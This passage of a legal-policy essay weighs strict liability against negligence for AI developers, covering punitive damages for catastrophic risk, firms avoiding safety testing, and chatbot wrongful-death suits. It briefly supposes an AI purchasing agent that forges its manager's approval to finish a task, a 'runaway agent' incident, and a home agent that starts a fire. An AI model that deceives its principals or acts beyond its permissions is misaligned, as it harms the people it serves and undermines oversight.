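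The White House then ordered Anthropic and other frontier developers to disclose any known incidents immediately and to help the affected organisations repair the damage. Such disclosures also affect later lawsuits, because a reasonable developer knows what has happened at its competitors. One company's report of a runaway agent can therefore make a similar accident at another company foreseeable, even if the second company has never tested for the problem.

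### Misuse and benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's broadest argument against strict liability is that it would make developers pay for the harm their models cause without paying them for the benefits. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into and empty a cryptocurrency wallet. The theft would not have happened without the lessons, so under a fully general rule of strict liability the developer would owe the victim the money. He thinks almost no court would accept that result. In another of his examples, a university carelessly adapts a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases. The original developer would be strictly liable for a wrong diagnosis, even though it had no reason to distrust the university.

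A developer that expects to pay in such cases will make its model less useful. Suppose people ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, and a few of them use the answer to harm themselves. A strictly liable developer would pay for every such injury and collect nothing for the accidents the same answers prevented, so it would train the model to refuse too often. Under a negligence rule, it would in principle pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

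Weil and Shavell both have an answer to this: governments can subsidise activities that benefit the public and still make those who carry them out pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the medicine. The developer would receive the subsidy whether or not the model answered, and would still avoid liability by having the model refuse. A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would work better, but the government would have to know which answers were useful.

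Most of these examples count against strict liability for all AI harm, but Weil's argument does not depend on a rule that broad. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also criticises proposals for across-the-board strict liability, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different AI harms. A court could impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and apply negligence to the programming lessons.

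Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without human help may qualify. It is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software does, or the ability to find them only in simple software. A court would have to decide how much risk each ability adds, as courts already do in negligence cases. The same ability may also help defenders. If attackers already have strong hacking models, a developer that gives one to hospitals and banks could prevent more attacks than it makes possible. Evidence of that benefit would help to justify the release in a negligence case, but it would not change what the developer owed under strict liability.

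### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

No court can award damages after human extinction, and a bankrupt developer would pay only a small part of the cost of a lesser catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts charge developers for these risks earlier, through punitive damages in cases where victims can still sue and the developer can still pay. The podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024) describes such disasters as "nearly catastrophic". Courts would award these damages even if nobody had been malicious or reckless, because the purpose would be to make the developer pay for the whole risk it took.

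In a simple version of the calculation, *q* is the probability of the catastrophe, *L* is its cost, *p* is the probability of an accident small enough to compensate, and *D* is the punitive award for that accident. The developer's expected punitive payment equals the expected cost of the catastrophe when *pD* = *qL*, so *D* = *qL*/*p*. If a model has a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost is $10 million. If it also has a 1% chance of causing a compensable accident, the punitive award for that accident should be $1 billion.

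Weil's formula bases punitive damages on how much precautions against a small harm would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose an AI purchasing agent misreads a number and orders forty chairs. A simple check on large orders would prevent this error but do nothing about larger dangers, so the developer would owe little or nothing in punitive damages. Suppose another agent forges its manager's approval to finish a purchase on time. The developer would owe heavy punitive damages, because preventing the forgery may require stopping the model from deceiving people in pursuit of a goal, which could also make a catastrophe less likely.

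Weil worries that firms would suppress only the warning signs. In the example above, a developer might find a cheap filter that cuts the chance of a compensable accident from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Its expected punitive damages would fall from $10 million to $1 million, and the public would lose most of its warnings. A court that noticed could raise the award to $10 billion to restore the incentive, but some developers could not pay it. The link between the two kinds of precaution is meant to prevent this, but it works only if a court can tell a real improvement from a filter that hides the problem.

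Under this scheme, if a developer's alignment evidence convinced the court that the chance of catastrophe was one in 10 million, the award in a single lawsuit would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. Unfavourable evidence would raise it just as steeply. However, there is no claims history for a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts could easily disagree about its probability by a factor of a thousand.

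US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process. If the victim in the example had lost $5 million, the $1 billion award would be 200 times the compensation.

### Developers that could not pay

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives weak incentives to a developer near insolvency. In his example, a $5 billion developer faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability, it picks the $10 million safety regime, which leaves a 1% risk and an expected total cost to the developer of $60 million. Under negligence, it picks the $50 million regime if courts set the standard there.

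But a court that applied the Learned Hand formula would set a higher standard. Moving from the $50 million regime to the $200 million one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so a firm that stopped at the $50 million regime would be in breach. The firm would not spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would ignore the standard and choose the $10 million regime, as it would under strict liability.

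Ramakrishnan allows for some of this when he writes that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely courts' decisions track the reduction in risk. If the firm thinks it has a better than 60% chance of winning in court with the $50 million regime and no chance with the $10 million regime, it will spend the $50 million. It would not spend $200 million even if it were certain to win.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the firm. The table below keeps his costs and risks but changes the developer's assets.

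| Safety regime | Assets needed under strict liability | Assets needed under negligence, if courts require this regime |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $50 million | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| $200 million | $37.5 billion | $30 billion |

As Ramakrishnan argues, negligence works for somewhat smaller firms than strict liability does in every row. But a firm with more than $37.5 billion would choose the strongest regime under either rule, and Google and Meta are worth far more than that. His objection is stronger for smaller developers, or for precautions that would only make an already ruinous catastrophe less severe.

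He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing may protect the company in court. Under strict liability they can't make that argument, so he expects executives and programmers to pay less attention to the risk. The lawyers could still argue that better testing prevents accidents, but they would have no special expertise on that question.

The example leaves out the punitive damages that Weil proposes for this problem, though they would not always solve it. Under the $10 million regime, the developer could not pay $195 billion of the $200 billion loss, leaving $1.95 billion of expected harm uncompensated. To charge the developer for this harm in advance, a court would have to award punitive damages after a smaller accident. If such an accident had a 50% chance of happening, the award would be $3.9 billion, which the developer could pay. If it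 had a 10% chance, the award would be $19.5 billion, almost four times what the developer owns. Weil also wants legislators to require developers to carry liability insurance.

### Bills that would impose strict liability

A legislature can impose strict liability without asking whether frontier AI meets the Restatement's conditions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for state legislators to introduce. The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), compares frontier development with blasting and handling toxic chemicals.

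The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers would be strictly liable only if the harm included at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Courts would not have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous, so the bill avoids Ramakrishnan's problem of drawing that line. But a developer whose model caused $900 million of property damage would face only the existing rules. On the reported facts, the break-in at Hugging Face would also fall far below the threshold.

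Under the model bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted unexpectedly or against its design. California has already barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, though it did not make them strictly liable. The bill has a different rule for developers that publish their models' weights. For five years they would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from later versions and uses of the model, but only if that harm was reasonably foreseeable. A victim could use the developer's own safety tests to help prove that the harm was foreseeable.

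Other proposals are narrower or less definite. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a state bill that would make chatbot providers strictly liable. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts announced a draft CLAIM Act in October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A law could do that with or without strict liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators of both parties to make the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable.

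State laws also depend on Congress not preempting them. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed federal proposals for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation because he thought it would remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place.

Kahn sees drawbacks in strict liability, which is gaining support. It could discourage developers from publishing their models and might push them to compete with their own customers. A developer that is liable for harm its customers cause with a model may prefer to run the final service itself, so that it can monitor how people use the model.

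The Future of Life Institute's bill would leave existing negligence claims in place, so victims of a catastrophe could sue for negligence and under strict liability at once. A developer could not use its test records to defeat the strict liability claim, but victims could use them to seek punitive damages.

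## Toxic chemicals and social media: why a firm may choose not to test

If victims can use a company's test records against it, the company may decide not to test. Legal scholars have described this problem for chemicals that may cause cancer or birth defects years after exposure. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that US courts made ignorance profitable by requiring victims to prove causation. A woman who blames a solvent for her cancer must produce research showing that the solvent can cause that kind of cancer. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do this research, because it knows exactly what the product contains and can often keep the formula secret. If the manufacturer does none, her claim will probably fail before a jury considers whether it was careful.

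Margaret Berger made a similar argument the same year. Ramakrishnan cites her article *Eliminating General Causation* to explain why a company may rationally decide against testing and disclosure. General causation means that a substance can cause a type of illness, not that it made a particular person ill. As her title suggests, Berger wanted courts to stop requiring victims to prove it.

### What nobody had tested

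Some questions about a chemical are beyond any practical experiment. To show with 95% confidence that a low dose causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to keep six million rodents for up to two years. Other questions stay open only because nobody has paid for the test. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, listed 33 laboratory tests for health hazards, one or two of which could provide a basic screening. In the mid-1990s, testing whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million. Wagner objects that courts made victims responsible for answering both kinds of question, including ones a manufacturer could have answered at reasonable cost.

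In 1984 the Council found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 chemicals that companies could sell without prior approval. *Toxic Ignorance* (Environmental Defense Fund, 1997) reported that basic safety facts were still missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce. Both findings predate 2016, when Congress gave regulators stronger powers to order tests.

Wagner looked at 43 chemicals and found that patents typically mentioned each one ten to a thousand times as often as toxicity studies did. There was almost no correlation between patents and long-term animal studies. This fits her theory that liability law discourages safety research, but it would also fit a market in which such research is unprofitable. Customers rarely pay more for a tested chemical, competitors can use published results for free, and a manager may have changed jobs long before anyone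 falls ill. Wagner accepts that nobody can prove that tort rules made manufacturers avoid research.

Testing gives a manufacturer only unreliable protection from liability. Some states allow a version of the development-risk defence, under which a company that did the best research available is not liable for a hazard that science discovered later. But victims can often choose where to sue, and may pick a state that does not allow it. Even in a state that allows it, if a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the company loses the defence and the victim can use any bad results against the company.

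### Thirty years of silicone implants

A firm that does not test its product adequately can also lose a lot of money in court. In 1992, after manufacturers had sold silicone breast implants for 30 years, a trade magazine reported that scientists would "finally" study systematically how silicone behaves in the body. In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning* (1994), the plaintiff presented evidence that Dow Corning had rushed the implants into production, tested them inadequately and ignored what it knew about harm to patients. The jury awarded her $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages, and a federal appeals court upheld the award. About two-thirds of the verdicts in favor of implant patients included punitive damages.

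It was much less clear whether the implants had caused the patients' illnesses. The physician Marcia Angell, who also criticised the manufacturers' conduct, argued that the courts had misunderstood the science. Wagner thinks juries may overlook weak evidence of causation when they see that a company avoided testing. If so, a company that never tests takes a risk even if its product is harmless, because it has no good studies to defend itself with. But this risk is a poor incentive to test, because the verdicts came decades after the decisions they punished and a company could not have predicted them from the formal rules on causation.

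### When testing is worth the money

In a 1992 paper, the economist Steven Shavell modelled how a company decides whether to gather information about risk. The decision depends on what victims can prove. Suppose, for example, that a product has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A test that always finds the flaw costs $5 million, and repairing the flaw costs $60 million.

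A company that tests, and repairs any flaw it finds, expects to pay $5 million for the test and an average of $12 million for repairs, which it has a one-in-five chance of needing. Without a test, the expected harm is $20 million, so testing saves society $3 million. But the company compares its $17 million cost with the damages it expects to pay if it doesn't test. If victims of the flaw would win with probability *w*, those damages are $20 million × *w*, so testing saves the company money only if *w* is above 85%.

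| Rule | Victims' chance of winning against an untested company | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing and repair | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, causation easy to prove | 100% | $20 million | $17 million | Test |
| Strict liability, causation hard to prove | 10% | $2 million | $17 million | Do not test |
| Negligence, judged by what the company actually knew | 0% | $0 | $17 million | Do not test |
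| Negligence with a duty to test, causation easy to prove | 90% | $18 million | $17 million | Test |
| Negligence with a duty to test, causation hard to prove | 10% | $2 million | $17 million | Do not test |

Under a negligence rule that considers only what the company actually knew, even a free test would be likely to leave the company worse off on average. A company that did not test would owe nothing. One that tested and found the flaw would have to spend $60 million on the repair or face $100 million in damages, so testing would cost a company $12 million on average. Wagner reports that Shavell concluded a company under such a rule may refuse information however cheap it is.

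He also concluded that strict liability would lead companies to gather the right amount of information. She objects that his conclusion assumes victims can get their evidence from somewhere other than the company. The first two rows of the table show how much his conclusion depends on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for an exploding boiler, but much less so for a cancer that appears 20 years after exposure and has many possible causes.

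A duty to test does not solve the problem of proof either. Under the Learned Hand formula, skipping the test is a breach, because testing and repair cost $17 million and prevent $20 million of harm. But the victims must still prove that the flaw injured them.

The example also assumes that the company can pay and that victims sue immediately. A company worth less than $85 million would save money by not testing even if victims were certain to win. A larger company would also save money if it paid the damages four years later and could earn 5% a year on the money in the meantime. Toxic injuries often take far longer than four years to appear.

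Wagner proposes to change who must prove causation. If a manufacturer had not done minimal safety tests, and an exposed person had a serious illness that the product might plausibly have caused, the court would presume that it did. The manufacturer could try to rebut this presumption, including with tests done after the lawsuit began. A manufacturer that had tested comprehensively and found its product safe would be immune from suit. In the example, testing would become the cheaper choice if the presumption raised the victims' chance of winning from 10% to 90%.

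The presumption could also make a company pay for illnesses that its product did not cause. To limit the burden on industry, Wagner suggests a grace period of five to ten years and possibly a cap on damages. She returns to the problem in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), which builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy". She wants liability rules to make companies investigate widespread harms that they have deliberately left unstudied, as well as disclose what they already know.

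### What Meta's own research did in court

Social media companies can study their users far more easily than outsiders can, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied its users. Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube now face thousands of lawsuits over claims that they designed their platforms to addict children, which they deny.

In a filing that became public in November 2025, lawyers for US school districts alleged that Meta had abandoned a 2020 study called Project Mercury because of its results. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. The first school district chosen for trial later settled with all the companies it had sued, so no jury in that case decided the dispute.

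In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's superior court ruled that Meta could not keep confidential messages in which its lawyers had advised its researchers on how to handle findings about harm to teenagers. Legal advice is normally confidential, but she applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said that the discussions were routine and that nobody had destroyed any findings. The ruling was about access to evidence and did not decide whether Meta was liable for harming anyone.

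The first of the Los Angeles cases went to trial in early 2026. In his opening statement, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, told jurors that Project Myst, a Meta survey of teenagers and their parents, had found that parental supervision did little to prevent compulsive use. Evidence like this can help a plaintiff by suggesting that the company knew of the danger and by weakening the argument that parents could have prevented the harm.

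In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the young woman $6 million. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes the verdict as a finding that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July. The amount of the award does not show how much the internal studies influenced the jury.

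New Mexico accused Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in March a jury found thousands of violations, which led to a $375 million penalty. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people, and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

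Later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle similar claims by nearly every other state. In late October it settled with two teenagers whose claims were about to go before a second Los Angeles jury. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that the trial would continue against Snap alone. A settlement ends a claim without a finding that the accusations are true.

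Research is most dangerous to a company that finds a problem and does nothing about it, which is what the plaintiffs say Meta did. If Meta had changed its platforms in response to the studies, the same documents might have helped to show that it took care. Another company might conclude from these cases that it should never study its users, but the cases do not show how such a company would fare, because former employees, outside scientists and young users could still testify against it.

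### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would remove only part of a company's reason to avoid evidence of carelessness, though in theory it would remove all of it. Evidence that a company knew of a danger can still support punitive damages and may lead a jury to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation for measurable losses alone can be too small to make companies careful.

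Evidence of causation also costs a company more under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose usage records would raise the victims' chance of proving causation in a $100 million case from 10% to 90%. Under strict liability, keeping the records adds $80 million to the company's expected damages. Under negligence, keeping them adds only $40 million if a court would find the company careful half the time. The same incentive gives a company a reason to publish a model's weights rather than log its use.

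Ramakrishnan therefore does not claim that negligence solves the problem, since it gives a company more reason to avoid evidence of fault, while strict liability gives the company more reason to avoid evidence of causation. He finds this especially troubling for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. But developers have at least some reason to test, because those sued over chatbots have already used their testing records to show that they took care.

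He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer injures someone without having taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example above, if victims had a 50% chance of winning, total damages would have to exceed $170 million, instead of $100 million, for the company to test. If they had a 10% chance, the figure would be $850 million, which many companies could not pay. He doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision.

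### What makes ignorance expensive

A regulator can require tests before a product goes on sale, so that no victim has to prove anything first. The National Research Council's figures suggest that this works to some extent. It found no toxicity information for 25% of drug ingredients and 38% of pesticide ingredients, both of which generally needed testing and approval. For ordinary commercial chemicals, the figure was 76% to 82%, depending on production volume. Drugs and pesticides also differ from other chemicals in ways besides regulation, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Even among drug ingredients, the Council could make a complete health assessment for only 18%.

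Regulation can also discourage research if it applies mainly to companies that report bad news. According to Wagner (2004), existing laws often fail to make companies assess the harm they may cause, and then impose additional regulation on those that do. In the early 1980s, manufacturers had to notify the US government before making a new chemical and include any test results they had. Only about 17% of the notices contained any information on long-term effects.

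Courts sometimes also impose a duty to test. In *International Harvester v. Sharoff* (1953), a federal appeals court held that a truck manufacturer should have run available tests that would have revealed a hidden flaw. A company can also be liable for a danger it should have known about. After reports that tampons were causing toxic shock syndrome, a California court treated follow-up studies as part of the research a manufacturer should do. But as the table shows, such duties have little effect when victims cannot prove causation.

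Judges can relax that burden when the defendant is responsible for the missing evidence. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), people living near a Missouri chemical plant blamed it for various illnesses. For eight years the plant had released toxic chemicals without recording many of the spills. The company had agreed with the state regulator to install monitors on some of its chimneys, but never did. The neighbours could not show which chemicals they had breathed or how much, but the court ruled for them because the company's conduct had made that proof impossible. Critics called the decision irrational. The court punished a company that had ignored its legal duty to keep records, so the ruling offers less help to plaintiffs suing a company that had no such duty.

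Reputation gives companies another reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than the damages do. But publicity can also discourage testing, because a worrying result may frighten customers before anyone sues. Bad publicity also has little effect on a manufacturer if nobody can connect an illness to a chemical the patient encountered decades ago.

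In medicine and aviation, by contrast, lawmakers protect some safety reviews from use in lawsuits. US states generally keep hospital peer review confidential so that doctors can discuss one another's mistakes. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations, though patients can obtain their own medical records. Federal law also prevents plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a plane crash as evidence in a damages suit. Pilots can report their own errors to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and regulators generally do not use the reports to punish them.

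NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people disclose more when disclosure is safe. It is harder to say how many accidents this has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. The effect of the hospital privileges is also hard to separate from other changes in medicine.

Most companies cannot rely on such a general privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and a federal appeals court refused to let the company withhold them. The court reasoned that companies would review safety anyway to avoid lawsuits. That is plausible when a sailor gets hurt on deck and everyone knows where it happened, but Wagner argues that it fails when nobody can trace the cause of an injury without the company's research.

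A privilege alone would not make the company in the example test its product. Suppose causation is hard to prove and the privilege keeps the victims' chance of winning at 10% even after the company finds the flaw. The company would rather face $10 million in expected damages than spend $60 million on the repair. Since it would not fix the flaw, it would have no reason to spend $5 million on the test. A privilege is more useful where companies already have a strong reason to fix what they find. Airlines have one because a crash is sudden and public, and investigators can usually trace it to the airline.

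## The chatbot lawsuits: safety testing as defence and as evidence

AI companies generally have no such privilege for their safety tests. When a family sues over a chatbot, its lawyers can ask for the developer's test results, design documents and internal messages before trial. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, notes that defendants can face broad demands for their internal testing and risk assessments even in cases they eventually win. Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have raised the question of what this material proves.

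### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk with invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among her claims.

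The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protected its words as speech. In May 2025 federal district judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about ideas in the conversations. The law firm K&L Gates, in *AI Product Liability* (2026), calls the case an early bellwether for plaintiffs who want to bring chatbot injuries under ordinary product law.

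To decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care, Florida courts ask whether its conduct created a foreseeable risk to others. Conway thought Garcia had alleged enough, because the company had released the app to the public and could control the risk. Garcia did not have to show that anyone could have foreseen these particular conversations. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not weigh any evidence about how carefully the company had tested its app.

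Google's earlier caution counted against it. The two founders had built a chatbot at Google before they left, and Garcia alleged that Google declined to release it because of safety concerns. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent her, reports that she sufficiently alleged that Google knew of the harms inherent in such a product and gave Character.AI significant help. Google's knowledge would have been harder to allege if it had never examined the earlier chatbot.

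In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

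They allege that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from months to a week to release the model sooner. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company never intervened. According to the complaint, OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm. This last allegation uses evidence of control against the developer, because a company that can make its chatbot refuse one kind of request will struggle to argue that it could not have made the chatbot refuse another.

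OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly before release and had published a scorecard. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company also denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

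Both sides rely on the same tests and the same chat history. Their accounts of the tests could both be accurate, because a week of testing might be thorough on some dangers and miss others. A scorecard OpenAI published for GPT-4o in August 2024 graded the model on cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy. Good grades on those subjects are very weak evidence of how the model would treat a suicidal teenager.

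A test of exactly that danger would be much better evidence of care. It would also show that OpenAI expected suicidal people to use ChatGPT, but that would do little harm to its defence, since a company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly claim to be surprised. The risk to OpenAI would come from a bad result. On the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Adam's conversations had gone on for months. The post appeared after his death, so it does not prove what OpenAI knew while he was alive, but his parents can ask whether better tests would have found the weakness in time.

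In November 2025 lawyers for other families asked the California courts to coordinate eight similar suits, all alleging that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026). By then there were 12 suits, including *Raine*. OpenAI had supported coordination, but the Raines had opposed it. The order also paused the cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until the courts assigned a trial judge.

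By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. *Raine* had not yet produced a reported verdict or a ruling on duty, product status or foreseeability.

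### What depends on product status

If ChatGPT is a product, a California plaintiff can prove a design defect under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) by showing that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, though the article expresses doubt that courts will extend strict products liability to language models. Evidence that OpenAI tested ChatGPT carefully is a weak defence against this argument, because a carefully tested product can still be less safe than consumers expect.

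Alternatively, under *Barker*, plaintiffs can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that has measured neither would find this very hard, so this version of product law gives developers a strong reason to test.

Whether a chatbot counts as a product may also decide whether jurors hear about later safety improvements. California's evidence rules normally stop a plaintiff from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. If the Raines can sue under strict product liability, they may be able to cite safeguards that OpenAI added after Adam died.

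### Unforeseeable users and unforeseeable models

Both cases still fit Ramakrishnan's finding that no developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Character Technologies argued that free speech protected it and that it provided a service. OpenAI pointed to its precautions and disputed the cause of death.

However, OpenAI has started to defend itself by describing its users, but not its model, as unpredictable. In its answer in *Raine*, it blames Adam's "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other kinds of misuse. In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

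A developer has good reasons not to argue in court that nobody can predict or prevent its model's failures. The next plaintiff can quote that argument to show that AI is abnormally dangerous, and it may also frighten customers. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy limits the argument too, although Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that the ban rules out autonomy only as a standalone defence. Defendants can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, so a developer can concede that its model acted alone and argue that the chain of events was too unusual to foresee.

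The argument about users may also fail when the victim was someone other than the user. One of the coordinated suits concerns Suzanne Adams, who had not misused ChatGPT but was killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, after he talked to it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit over Soelberg's own suicide continue alongside the state case. That ruling was about which court should hear the claims, not whether OpenAI could have foreseen either death.

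### A stove fire in court

The chatbot cases are mostly about conversations, but the dispute over foreseeability will be sharper when an agent acts by itself. Abungu imagines an agent that runs a home's devices and turns on an electric stove while the resident sleeps. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation.

Suppose the resident had asked the agent to have the kitchen ready for an early breakfast. The developer would describe the accident narrowly, saying that the agent misread an unusual request, turned on a burner at 3 a.m. and set fire to a tea towel that happened to be there. The resident would say that an agent with control of a stove turned it on at a dangerous time. If the judge uses the developer's description to decide whether the developer owed a duty of care, the resident may lose before trial.

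Other scholars also favour the broader description. Weil would hold a developer liable if it could have expected the general risk, and the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch thinks it is enough that the category of harm was foreseeable. Abungu adds a reason why the developer, not the victim, should bear the uncertainty. He argues that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable because of "abstraction choices" by their developers, who often prefer accuracy and efficiency to designs that people can understand and predict. In his view, it would be unfair to let a developer escape liability because of unpredictability it engineered.

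His reform has three parts:

- Courts should keep the existing law wherever its approach to foreseeability already favours plaintiffs.
- When deciding duty, they should replace detailed inquiries into the facts with clear categories. It should be enough that autonomous agents can foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse.
- They should still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause, so that liability does not become unlimited.

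The developer of the stove agent would therefore owe the resident a duty, and the dispute would be about breach. A jury might ask why the agent could turn on a burner without checking that somebody was awake. Test records would help a careful developer, and the resident would still have to prove that the developer had failed to take a reasonable precaution.

Abungu's point about choice is stronger for some decisions than for others. The developer chose to let the agent operate a stove without confirmation. It had less choice about how opaque the underlying model was, because nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable one whose reasoning people can fully follow. Under his categories, a developer that gave up some performance for a more predictable agent would also owe the same duty as one that did not. Its choice could help it only later, when breach or proximate cause is considered.

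Ramakrishnan's proposed rule for clear malfunctions would make it easier to prove breach. He borrows it from products liability, where a jury may infer a defect if the brakes fail on a new car that nobody has altered or mistreated, even if no one can identify the faulty part. His malfunction doctrine would cover conduct that resembles a crime and clear violations of legitimate expectations of safe performance. Nobody expects a household agent to heat an empty kitchen at night, so the resident could probably get the case to a jury without identifying a missing safeguard or test. The developer could respond with evidence that it took care.

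To see how this might change the value of testing, suppose the developer expects ten such fires, each causing $2 million of harm, and a thorough testing programme costs $5 million. The table shows the damages the developer expects to pay, using made-up but plausible chances that a victim wins.

| Rule | Chance of winning against a developer with poor records | Chance of winning against a developer with good records | Damages saved by good records |
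|---|---|---|---|
| Victim must identify a missing precaution | 20% | 10% | $2 million |
| Victim can rely on the malfunction | 70% | 30% | $8 million |

The programme is worth its cost as a legal defence only under the malfunction doctrine. The example leaves out the fires that testing would prevent, and preventing them would make the programme more valuable under both rules. It also assumes that the test results are good or that the developer fixes the faults it finds, since records of an unrepaired fault would help the victims.

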